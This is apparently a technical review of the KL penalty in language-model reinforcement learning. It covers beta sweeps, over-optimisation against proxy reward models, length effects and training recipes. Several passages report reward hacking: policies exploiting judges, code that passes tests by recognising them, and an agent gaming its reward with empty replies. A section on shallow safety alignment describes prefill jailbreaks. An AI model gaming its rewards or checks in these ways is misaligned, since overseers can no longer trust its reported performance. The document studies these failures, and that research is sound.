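Sampling temperature can also cause a mismatch between the computed log-probabilities and the distribution the tokens were sampled from, so OpenAI's code divides the logits by the temperature before computing log-probabilities. When Hugging Face left out this step in an informal test, the KL rose faster than expected and performance suffered.

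Clipping the estimates introduces a different error. To avoid numerical problems, verl limits the log-ratio inside k3 to between −20 and 20, then caps k3 itself at 10. The cap applies when the policy gives a token less than about a fourteenth of the probability the reference policy gives it, or more than about 60,000 times that probability. Beyond either point, the clipped k3 is constant and its gradient is zero.

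With k3 in the loss, capping the estimate can nearly eliminate the penalty's gradient where the policy has drifted furthest from the reference. When B is at 99% in the two-reply example, almost all of the gradient towards the reference policy comes from the rare A replies, whose estimate is 84.5. Capping that estimate at 10 removes their contribution and reduces the average gradient from 0.89 to 0.009. The penalty then does very little to stop the policy from dropping A, even though the logged KL stays positive.

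## Experiments that vary the strength of the penalty

The derivations show how much drift a given β allows, but not whether drift makes the replies better or worse. To find out, researchers train the same model several times with different values of β or different KL targets and compare the results. As a policy drifts, its score on the reward it was trained on usually keeps rising, so the more informative experiments have people or a second, stronger reward model judge the replies.

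### Early experiments

Ziegler and colleagues plotted reward against KL for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which continued book excerpts for 24 tokens. The reward was the log odds that the text was positive, according to a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Reward rose with KL across the whole range the researchers tried, and the samples became less natural.

The estimate of the best attainable reward covers only low KLs because it reweights samples from the reference policy. Representing a policy K nats away takes roughly e^K samples, which is about 22,000 at 10 nats and nearly 500 million at 20 nats. The unpenalised runs, which produced gibberish, are at the high-KL end of the curve.

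This experiment tested how well PPO optimises a known reward, so the classifier's score was the true reward. Human preferences differed from that score. In a separate test, labelers preferred a policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons over one trained on the classifier 77% of the time. But the labelers did not rate policies at a range of KL values, so the curve does not show the KL value at which their approval would have peaked.

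Stiennon and colleagues varied the penalty in a summarisation task and had people judge the results. The labelers' approval rose and then fell as the penalty weakened. But all the summaries were short, so total KL and mean per-token KL rose together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The reward model was also an early version, and with a better one the policy might have been able to move further from the reference model before approval fell.

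According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, β values of 0.01 to 0.02 worked best in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, and both β = 0 and β = 2 gave poor results. The main runs used β = 0.02, a reward model with 6 billion parameters and replies of up to about 1,000 tokens. Each run covered 256,000 replies in 500 batches of 512.

The earlier bound on the optimal policy's drift, its gain in reward divided by β, shows how different these settings are:

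| β | KL limit per unit of reward gained | Per token, 100-token reply | Per token, 1,000-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 nats | 1 nat | 0.1 nats |
| 0.02 | 50 nats | 0.5 nats | 0.05 nats |
| 2 | 0.5 nats | 0.005 nats | 0.0005 nats |

At β = 2, the optimal policy differs little from the reference policy. If one reply scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other reply rise by only 65%.

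Most InstructGPT replies were probably far shorter than the 1,000-token cap. The example answers that labelers wrote for the supervised stage averaged 38 tokens on their own prompts and 88 on customers' prompts. The 100-token column is therefore more realistic, and a β of 0.02 constrained each token only loosely.

In early RLHF runs for InstructGPT, performance fell on standard language benchmarks such as SQuAD and DROP. OpenAI reduced this decline by mixing in gradients from GPT-3's pretraining data. Like the KL penalty, these gradients help keep the model near its earlier behaviour, so training without them might need a different β.

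### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a "gold" model, OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model. For each of 100,000 pairs of replies, they labelled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies from the GPT-3 family, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the results. Gold scores were scaled to a variance of 1, with the initial policy's average at 0.

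They optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. The gold score followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of this KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. They chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

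The curve for reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d), has its own a and b. The formula cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Fits to low-KL data were also checked against results at higher KLs, but in this case the formula had been chosen after those results were seen.

The constants show what sets the best amount of drift:

- **Size of the reward model.** Larger proxies had a smaller b, while a hardly changed. The peak at d = exp(a/b − 1) therefore moves to a higher KL, and the gold score there is higher.
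- **Amount of preference data.** More comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were little better than chance.
- **Size of the policy.** A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but the two peaked at almost the same KL.

In these experiments, the useful KL budget depended on the reward model and hardly at all on the policy. This gives anyone who replaces the reward model a reason to look for a new KL target, even if nothing else changes.

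### The penalty as early stopping

Most of these runs had no KL penalty, but one experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, varied it. The KL kept rising throughout training when there was no penalty and levelled off under the stronger penalties.

Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against KL and found that runs with different penalties all followed the same curve. The penalty changed how far along the curve a run went, but at any given KL the replies scored no higher than they did without a penalty. The researchers call the effect "akin to early stopping".

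At the same KL, penalised runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones. This is expected in theory, because the penalty discourages drift that earns no reward, so the policy gains more reward per nat. But the penalised runs' gold scores were no higher, which means the extra reward was proxy error. A trainer who compares settings by proxy reward per nat would wrongly conclude that the penalty improves the replies.

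If the penalty only has the same effect as stopping a run early, a single unpenalised run can replace much of a β sweep. Developers can save checkpoints during the run, have people judge them, and record the KL at which quality peaks. They can then use that checkpoint or train a new model with a KL target at that level. A penalty is still more convenient, because a run whose KL levels off near that value does not have to be stopped at the right moment.

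The formula also shows how much precision the choice requires. If x is the square root of the ratio between a run's KL and the KL at the peak, the gold score as a share of its maximum is x(1 − ln x), whatever the values of a and b:

| KL relative to the peak | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| one tenth | 68% |
| one quarter | 85% |
| one half | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 times | 92% |
| 4 times | 61% |
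| 7.4 times | 0% |
| 10 times | −48% |

Missing the best KL by a factor of two in either direction loses less than a tenth of the gain. Larger errors do more harm when KL is too high than when it is too low, so the stronger penalty is safer when the best β is uncertain. If scores are normally distributed and training reaches the optimum, KL is proportional to 1/β². Doubling the best β then keeps 85% of the gain, halving it keeps 61%, and cutting it to about a third leaves the policy worse than before training.

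The InstructGPT sweep roughly fits this picture. Values of 0.01 and 0.02 both did well, as expected near a flat peak. If 0.02 was close to ideal, β = 2 would cut the KL by a factor of 10,000 and leave about 6% of the gain, though the formula is unreliable when the KL is so close to zero.

Gao and colleagues warn that the early-stopping result may be particularly sensitive to PPO settings, and they mostly used the defaults. They tested the penalty with one policy size and one proxy size. Slowing the drift through PPO's own limit on each update also seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did, though they don't know why. That difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the final KL matters.

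The gold model is also a reward model of the same family as the proxies, so exploiting a flaw they share would look like real improvement. Errors in the original human labels don't appear in this setup. The researchers saw similar curves in WebGPT, a question-answering system, but did not repeat the experiment with human judges.

They also did not treat reply length as a variable. They mention that in other InstructGPT experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. If that also happened here, some of the growth in total KL came from longer replies and some from more drift per token, and a plot of total KL combines the two.

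The same formula predicts that fresh preference data would raise the peak gain, which the penalty could not do. If the trainer retrains the reward model k times on replies from the latest policy, each new proxy is as good as the last, and distances in d add up from round to round, then the peak gain is k times as large, at k² times the KL. Four rounds would quadruple the gain and use 16 times as many nats. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

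### Later experiments with learned rewards

Brown and colleagues varied β for PPO and for KLQ, their alternative algorithm, which learns the value of each possible next token. They tested both on two standard tasks, summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and answering as a helpful and harmless assistant (HH), and plotted reward-model score against final KL on held-out prompts. On each task, the curves for the two algorithms were nearly the same, which suggests that the trade-off is not specific to PPO. But they measured performance with a reward model's score, which can improve at a given KL while quality stays the same, as Gao's penalised runs show.

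*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports a case in which a stronger penalty helped. In PPO training, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but increased the policy's win rate. Lowering the cap on the reward had a similar effect. The effects are similar because both changes shrink the bound on drift, the first by increasing β and the second by reducing the gain in reward.

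This result is compatible with the penalty acting only as early stopping. The run at 0.01 may have gone past the peak, and the run at 0.1 may have stayed closer to it. To show that the penalty improves quality beyond that, an experiment would have to compare each penalised policy with an unpenalised checkpoint at the same KL.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that strengthening the KL penalty made little difference to how much policies exploited the judge that supplied their reward. The paper trained Llama-3.1-8B with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. The training judge was a language model, fine-tuned from Qwen3-14B, that scored replies without reasoning about them first. The paper measured exploitation using scores from a much larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b.

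One possible explanation is that the penalty was too weak to hold the policy back, since the effect of β = 0.1 depends on the scale of the judge's scores. Another is that the exploits needed little drift. A stock phrase that raises the judge's score might add 10 nats once per reply, which is a penalty of one reward unit at β = 0.1. The policy would keep the phrase if it raised the score by more than that. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues on heavy-tailed rewards describes the extreme case, in which an exploit incurs almost no penalty. A larger β would correct a weak penalty, but exploits that need little drift require a better judge.

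The two studies therefore disagree about whether raising β to 0.1 reduces reward hacking, but their β values are not directly comparable because the effect of a given β also depends on reward scale, the placement of the KL estimate and reply length. Reporting both final KL and gold score for each run would make comparison easier than relying on β.

Ackermann and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that no single curve relates quality to KL. Resetting the reference policy worked better than lowering β, although both should lead to the same optimum, and longer intervals between resets improved the trade-off between KL and gold reward. Policies at the same KL can therefore differ in quality, depending on the path that training took. Gao's curve may describe runs that follow much the same path and stop at different points.

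### Experiments with verifiable rewards

The KL penalty is less needed when a checker supplies the reward, because over-optimisation is less of a worry. *DAPO* (2025) omits the penalty, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. The experiments mostly support a weaker penalty too. In Shah and colleagues' stable training runs, a lower β gave higher accuracy. Jia and colleagues also saw the lowest accuracy at their largest β, although they changed the reward gap at the same time.

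A checker can also accept replies that cheat, such as a program that passes a test suite by recognising the tests. If every accepted reply earns the same reward, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each one by the same factor, so the share of accepted replies that cheat stays the same as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows that keeping a policy close to the reference policy's mix of cheating and other responses can be a disadvantage. A network shares its weights across prompts, so what it learns on one prompt changes its behaviour on others. In some settings this made cheating rarer than under the reference policy, and in others much more common. In one setting where cheating had become rarer, raising β to 0.3 brought the policy back to the reference policy's mix, and accuracy, averaged over ten random seeds, fell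 from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only if the reference policy's mix is better than what training would reach without it.

Some of the lost accuracy may have a simpler cause, which is that β = 0.3 is a strong penalty when an accepted reply earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. With those rewards, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of acceptance by 28, so a model whose replies the checker accepted 10% of the time would reach only 76%. The result is therefore weak evidence about values of β a hundred times smaller.

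*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the longest episodes in this group. It trained agents to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 as the main model. Each episode could run to 65,536 tokens and 64 tool calls, and the reward came from automated tests of the final result. Training often collapsed after about 300 of the planned 500 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe, but runs with the penalty earned less reward overall than runs without it.

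The penalty was there to prevent training collapses, not to stop the policy from exploiting a reward model. Ivison and colleagues trace the collapses partly to small numerical differences between the software that generated the episodes and the software that updated the policy. They got better results by addressing the instability directly. They computed the model's final layer at higher precision, sampled 32 episodes per task instead of 8, and replaced GRPO with a variant called DPPO, which ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two systems. The penalty did not address the cause of the instability, and it also restrained drift that the task required.

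Shah and colleagues had a better result in asynchronous training, where a penalty of 0.005 stabilised runs that were unstable without one. The terminal agents also trained asynchronously, but on much longer episodes, which could explain part of the difference. If an agent drifts by 0.01 nats per token over 20,000 tokens, even a penalty with a β of 0.001 subtracts 0.2 from its reward, which is a fifth of the total if success earns 1.

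This remains a guess, because Ivison and colleagues say only that the penalty was small, and they compare runs with it to runs without it. The lower reward could mean that the penalty blocked useful changes, or that it slowed learning and the penalised runs would have caught up later. They also did not test the penalty at different episode lengths. In pilot experiments without that comparison, instability grew after 10 turns and did not appear in episodes of fewer than 5. Long episodes may therefore be where a stabiliser is most needed and where a summed penalty subtracts the most from the reward.

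### What a sweep at one length leaves open

These experiments varied β, but the task set the length of the replies. Ziegler's policies wrote 24 tokens and Stiennon's at most 48, while the terminal agents could write more than 65,000. The studies also differ in model, reward and algorithm, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of length.

Whether a β can be reused on longer replies depends on which kind of drift from the reference policy harms quality. Suppose a sweep on 100-token replies finds that 0.02 is best. If quality suffers when the whole reply becomes too improbable under the reference policy, total KL is what needs limiting, and 0.02 should still work at 10,000 tokens. If quality suffers when each sentence drifts too far, the trainer needs to allow the same KL per token. The total KL allowed is then 100 times as large, and β would have to fall to 0.0002 for the same gain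 in reward.

A sweep of β at one reply length can't distinguish between the two accounts. To do that, researchers would need to test several values of β at each of several reply lengths, using the same reward scale throughout and a judge independent of the training reward. They would also need to report total KL, mean per-token KL and average reply length for each run, because a stronger penalty can lead to shorter replies.

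## Evidence on response length and where the drift falls

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) came closer to separating the effects of total KL and KL per token than the β sweeps did. They gave an agent a fixed amount of KL for a whole conversation, then doubled the conversation's length without raising that amount.

### A fixed budget for a whole conversation

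The agent plays a teacher who exchanges written messages with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model without instruction training, writes the student's messages and is also the reference policy for the teacher's lines. Each time the student replies, a classifier scores how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and that score is the agent's reward. The episode ends when the transcript, counting both speakers, reaches 256 tokens.

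Cohen and colleagues first tried an ordinary KL penalty with a constant β and had trouble tuning it. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never started learning.

A simple calculation suggests why the usable range of β might be so narrow. Suppose a strategy adds 10 reward units to an episode, and the reference policy would adopt it with probability e^−20. The optimal policy's log-odds of adopting it are 10/β − 20, so it uses the strategy in 99% of episodes at β = 0.4 and in 3% at β = 0.6. A limit of 10 nats on the KL divergence would allow the strategy in about half of episodes.

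The researchers therefore built a hard KL limit into the policy. At each token, the network outputs the share of its remaining KL budget to use. The code mixes the network's proposed distribution with the reference policy's until the KL at that token matches that amount. It then samples a token and deducts the token's log-ratio from the budget. The full budget grew from zero to 10 or 20 nats over the first half of training.

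With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, and these count as neutral, with a score of 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so many of these rewards fit into one episode, and the agent made room for more by switching from double to single line spacing. Most of the KL from empty replies came from the first few. After those, the reference policy itself gave further empty replies a high probability, so they added little KL. The agents with 10 nats used nearly all of their budget on the same change but could not reliably produce silence.

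Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare the transcripts. It judged the untrained reference policy to be the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents. It also preferred the 10-nat agents to the 20-nat agents 82% of the time.

With 10 nats of KL, an agent can routinely do something that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the reference policy assigns too high a probability to such behaviour, and the agent differs more from the people who wrote Mixtral's training text than its KL suggests.

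Cohen and colleagues then continued training with 512-token episodes and the same total KL budgets, which halved the KL per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent for the 10-nat agents and became more frequent for the 20-nat agents. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens and one of 10 nats over 256 tokens both average 0.04 nats per token, but the agents with the larger total gave empty replies more often. The researchers therefore advise practitioners to think in terms of total KL instead of KL per token.

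The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. They trained only one layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. The longer runs started from agents that had already learned to be silent. These runs show that the habit persists at a lower KL per token, but a new agent might not discover it at 512 tokens.

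### A theorem on simple strategies

Cohen and colleagues also prove that a policy can reach nearly the highest possible reward at a limited total KL, however long it acts. They assume that the reference policy is an ideal Bayesian imitator of trusted people that uses Solomonoff induction. It considers every computable model of their behaviour and gives each one a prior weight of 2^−n, where n is the length of the model's program in bits.

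The proof uses an event that has never happened before. Every model in the mixture has a twin that behaves identically until the event occurs and then pursues reward. The twin's program is Δ bits longer, to describe the event, the reward function and the reward level to reach, plus a constant for the search procedure. A model and its twin make the same predictions before the event, so past data cannot change their relative weights, and the twins keep at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. A policy that acts as the twins do after the event therefore has a KL of at most Δ ln 2 nats, or about 0.69Δ, from the reference policy.

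More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. As the data grows, the complexity of the simplest such event increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No one can run Solomonoff induction, and the theorem shows only that such a policy exists. The bound may also be large. A hundred bytes of extra code are 800 bits, or 555 nats, so the theorem does not by itself predict a takeover for 10 or 20 nats. The experiment supports part of the argument, because the agent exploited a simple behaviour that the reference policy had not ruled out. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's policy is simple because it earns a high reward, while silence is simple for other reasons.

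As a remedy, they propose a more cautious reference policy. It would give each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model gives it, and the remaining probability would go to asking a person for help. With high probability, a KL limit measured from this policy would be at least as strict as one measured from the trusted people. There is no practical way to compute this policy yet.

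### Long reasoning and short decisions

For reasoning models, the opposite concern is that a penalty summed over thousands of tokens may hold back useful changes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalise this concern in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*. They divide a reply into attempts at the problem, each often hundreds of tokens long, and decisions about whether to stop or try again, which they treat as single tokens. An attempt of L tokens contributes L log-ratios to the penalty and a decision contributes one, so if the log-ratios are of similar size throughout, the penalty on the attempt is about L times as large. They conclude that the KL penalty restrains how a model writes its attempts but leaves it fairly free to improve its judgement of when to revise them.

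The count is correct, but the conclusion depends on the log-ratios being similar in size. The optimal policy described earlier drifts only at tokens that change the reward the reply is likely to get, so a long attempt need not incur a penalty of order L. Deciding to try again also leads to the penalty for the next attempt, as the paper's recursion shows. The theorem therefore establishes a difference in immediate penalties if the log-ratios are similar in size, but it does not prove that the model learns one skill more slowly than the other.

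Zhao and colleagues assume the result that their numerical example is meant to illustrate. In the example, a model answers "What is 7 * 8?" with one of two eight-token answers, and a single number sets the probability of the correct one. They multiply the log-ratio for the whole answer by eight and find that the penalty's gradient is 0.186 for answering and 0.079 for the decision to try again. But by the chain rule, the log-ratio for the whole answer already includes all eight tokens. Without the factor of eight, the same calculation gives 0.003 for answering and 0.021 for trying again, which reverses the order.

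Their experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four- and five-digit numbers, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating worked solutions that included corrections. On products of three-digit and six-digit numbers, reinforcement learning reached 90% accuracy and imitation reached 49%. On harder problems, the model trained by reinforcement learning still rejected roughly half of its wrong answers, while the model trained by imitation rejected almost none. These results fit the claim that reinforcement learning improves the decision to revise. They don't show whether the penalty contributed, because β was 0.001 in every reinforcement learning run. The code also put the penalty in the loss, while the theorem concerns a penalty in the reward.

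*Don't Peek at the Answer* proves a related lemma that, when models learn from majority votes among their own answers, a token-wise penalty favours concentrating drift on the final answer instead of spreading it over the reasoning. The proof is that every token's k3 estimate is zero or positive, so drifting at more positions adds more penalty, while the reward depends only on whether the answers agree.

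This applies the earlier contrast between one-off and diffuse change to answers and reasoning. The comparison could reverse if the reasoning made the favoured answer extremely improbable, a case the proof does not cover. The lemma also does not apply when the checker has the correct answer, because agreement on a wrong answer would then receive no reward.

The paper also found that, under majority voting with replies of up to 3,072 tokens, KL on the answer tokens rose sharply during training, while KL on the reasoning tokens grew much more slowly. But β was 0.005 in all the runs, and the reward itself may explain the pattern. When the researchers stopped the reward's gradient from acting on the answer tokens, KL on those tokens stayed low. Training remained stable when they let a quarter of that gradient through, but half led to a gradual decline and three quarters to a rapid collapse. The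 reward's direct effect on the answer tokens therefore seems to cause the drift, and the small penalty on a short answer at most allows it.

The advice of Cohen and colleagues is sound for judging risk. A low KL per token is weak evidence that a long reply is safe, because one early switch can change everything after it. A tight limit on total KL is harder to recommend for long reasoning. A limit of ten nats did not fully prevent the silence, yet over a 10,000-token solution it averages only 0.001 nats per token. The best policy under a checker might stay within that limit, but in practice shared weights and noisy updates spread drift over more tokens. Where the reward is reliable, this drift may be harmless, and a limit tight enough to stop an exploit would mostly restrain learning.

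### Drift by token position

The clearest evidence of drift at the start of a reply comes from safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their pretrained versions. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests, then measured the KL between each chat model and its pretrained version at every token of those answers. The KL was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

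Another of their experiments shows why changing so few tokens can be enough to make a model refuse. The pretrained Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The pretrained models already continue a refusal as a refusal, so training only has to change the opening. Changing only the opening also leaves the chat models open to attack. When an attacker supplies the first tokens of a harmful answer, the attack's success rate rises from near zero to over 50%.

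These measurements differ from the sequence KL that RLHF penalises, because another model wrote the answers. A chat model that nearly always refuses hardly ever writes the later tokens of a harmful answer, so during training those positions contribute almost nothing to the reward or the penalty. Qi and colleagues make the same point about the reward.

They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured KL on the model's own replies. The drift from the original chat model was again largest at the early positions, and after six gradient steps the share of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The training loss had no KL term, so drift can concentrate at the early positions even when no KL penalty favours it.

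With other methods, the drift falls elsewhere. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding whether to answer or refuse. The KL between its aligned and unaligned versions spreads over this assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision and then fades. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety, reports high KL throughout replies to safety prompts and low KL on general ones. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) adjusts individual replies without training the model, and its KL spreads evenly over the positions. These comparisons show that the method affects where drift falls, but none varies β, so they don't show how the penalty affects it.

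### Weighting the penalty by token

If some tokens matter far more than others, trainers could penalise them differently. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained a small language model on a simple arithmetic task and found that a few "critical tokens" dramatically affected the outcome. They changed the KL penalty to favour exploration at those tokens, which made reinforcement learning more efficient. Chen and colleagues' ARES similarly lowers the penalty where the model is uncertain.

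To protect a safety-trained model from later fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues use an objective that limits change most strongly at the first few tokens. They report that this makes the safety training more persistent.

The two proposals suit different rewards. In arithmetic, a checker can verify whether a new choice at a critical token was right, so making that choice easier to explore carries little risk. In the silent-teacher experiment, the critical tokens are the ones that begin the agent's first few empty replies. Cutting the penalty on those tokens to a tenth would make a switch of 20 nats count as 2, and the exploit would be easier to reach. With token weights, the summed penalty is also no longer the sequence KL, so limiting it does not directly limit how improbable a whole reply may become under the reference policy.

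### Effects of the penalty on length

A summed penalty pushes the policy toward shorter replies, but learned reward models often give higher scores to longer ones. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B with PPO on general question answering (WebGPT), technical question answering (Stack) and conversation (RLCD). They compared their usual β of 0.04 with 0.12 and found that larger values kept training from converging.

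To estimate how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped replies by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared scores before and after training within each group. Gains within a group cannot come from a shift towards longer groups. The table shows average reply lengths and the share of the reward gain that Singhal and colleagues reported within groups.

| Task | Length before PPO | Length at β = 0.04 | Length at β = 0.12 | Gain within length groups, β = 0.04 | Gain within length groups, β = 0.12 |
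|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 120 tokens | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 250 tokens | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 97 tokens | 27.2% | 19.1% |

Tripling β nearly eliminated the growth in length on WebGPT but made little difference on the other two tasks. On Stack, replies were already close to the length limit. The stronger penalty also lowered the reward on every task, and simulated judges preferred the replies from the weaker penalty in 55% to 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the reward gain within groups of similar-length replies was 0.02 units at the lower β and 0.03 at the higher one. This gain made up a larger share of the total at the higher β mainly because the total shrank from 0.82 to 0.20. The stronger penalty reduced optimisation overall without shifting it towards better replies of the same length.

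In a further experiment, the reward depended only on length and peaked at a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. Without a KL penalty, replies averaged 167 tokens on WebGPT and 163 on RLCD. With the penalty, they averaged 118 and 98, well below the targets. On Stack, replies averaged 248 tokens without the penalty and 252 with it.

The penalised policies also beat the starting model more often, winning 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 53% and 51% without the penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive padding has a high KL, so the penalty pushes the policy to add length through fuller descriptions instead.

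Stopping later does not by itself have to add much KL. If lengths are exponentially distributed, as in the earlier example, raising the average from 100 to 230 tokens would add about 0.5 nats, a penalty of only 0.02 at β = 0.04 and 0.06 at β = 0.12. Real lengths probably vary less, which would increase the KL. The effect on WebGPT may also come from drift in the extra tokens, or from the stronger penalty slowing training overall.

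Replies can also shrink without any KL penalty, so a drop in length during a penalised run does not by itself show that the penalty caused it. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with β set to 0 and a checker supplying the reward. Reply length fell sharply soon after training began, and accuracy fell with it. The cause was the value function, which they had initialised from a reward model, as is common. The reward model gave low scores to unfinished replies, so each further token seemed to improve the outcome. Because these errors add up over the tokens that follow, early tokens received inflated advantages, and the policy learned to favour short replies. Training the value function on replies from a fixed policy before starting PPO prevented the collapse.

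### Distant rewards and nearby penalties

PPO can also weaken the final reward relative to the KL penalty through the way it estimates advantages. The usual method, generalised advantage estimation, first computes an error for each token:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is the reward at that token and V is the value function's prediction. It then adds up the current and later errors, giving an error l tokens ahead the weight λ^l. With an in-reward penalty, a token's own KL cost is part of δₜ and counts in full. The reply's score enters only at the last token.

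If the value function is accurate, this does little harm, because V rises as soon as the policy writes a token that improves the reply's expected reward. If V barely responds, the reward affects the early tokens' advantages only through the final error. Yuan and colleagues describe λ = 0.95 as the common default. At that setting, the first token of a 24-token reply receives 31% of the final error. A token 200 positions before the end receives 0.0035%, so a reward of 1 adds only 0.000035 to its advantage. With β at 0.02, a log-ratio of 0.01 nats subtracts 0.0002, almost six times as much.

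The policy is learning from a distorted estimate in which a useful early change can look worse than no change, although the objective and its optimum are the same. This could make a summed penalty seem too strong for long replies when the problem is the value function. The same λ often sets the value function's training targets. It weakens the final reward there too, so the value function is slow to learn which early tokens matter.

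Yuan and colleagues therefore use two settings: λ = 1 for training the value function, which passes the full reward back to every token, and a lower λ for the policy, which reduces noise. With both this change and the pretrained value function, accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 5.6% to 41.9% in runs with an 8,000-token context. With λ = 1 for the value function throughout, the policy reached these accuracies:

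| λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

The run listed without separate settings also scored 29.4% and matches the λ = 1 run on two other measures, so it probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, no run used a pretrained value function that kept learning at λ = 0.95, and the experiment does not isolate the harm from the fading reward. Because β was 0, the experiment also does not test the competition between reward and KL cost, which follows from the formula.

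GRPO avoids this problem because it has no value function and gives every token in a reply the same advantage, so the reward does not fade with distance. A KL penalty in the loss bypasses advantage estimation, although in PPO the reward still passes through it. Cohen and colleagues used PPO without generalised advantage estimation or discounting, so their agent could learn to use its KL budget in the first few turns to start a silence that earned reward over the rest of the conversation.

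## What published training recipes use, 2019 to 2026

Published recipes use values of β from 0.0001 to 0.15, and since 2025 many have dropped the KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy. Each recipe records what worked for one team with a particular model, reward and response length. Most teams chose β together with many other settings and did not test it separately, so the recipes are observational evidence.

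### From a controller to a small constant to no penalty

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used an adaptive controller for β in their style tasks and a constant β in their summarisation experiments. A constant β later became the norm. OpenAI's InstructGPT used 0.02 in 2022. According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, used 0.04. GRPO also moved the penalty from the reward to the loss. Lambert reports that Open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training library, now applies a constant β of 0.05 in the loss.

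In March 2025, *DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty for a model trained to write long mathematics solutions. Two 2026 reports on large open-weight models, *GLM-5* and *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, also describe training tool-using agents without a penalty towards a fixed reference. Lambert reports the same for Kimi K3, a later model from Moonshot AI, which also developed Kimi K2.5, and Ivison and colleagues set β to 0 for their terminal agents. But *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept a very small penalty for agents that operate everyday applications and repair software.

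In the table, a dash marks a setting that does not apply, and a blank cell marks a missing value.

| Year | System | β towards a fixed reference | How β was set | Placement | Reply length in tokens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | 0.15 at the start | adaptive controller | reward | 24 | learned |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 0.1 (news), 0.03 (Reddit) | constant | reward | | learned |
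| 2022 | InstructGPT | 0.02 | constant | reward | up to about 1,000 | learned |
| 2024 | DeepSeekMath | 0.04 | constant | loss | | |
| 2025 | *DAPO* | none | — | — | up to 20,480 | checker |
| 2026 | *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | none | — | — | | checkers and judge models |
| 2026 | *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | none | — | — | | checkers and judge models |
| 2026 | Kimi K3, as reported by Lambert | none | — | — | | |
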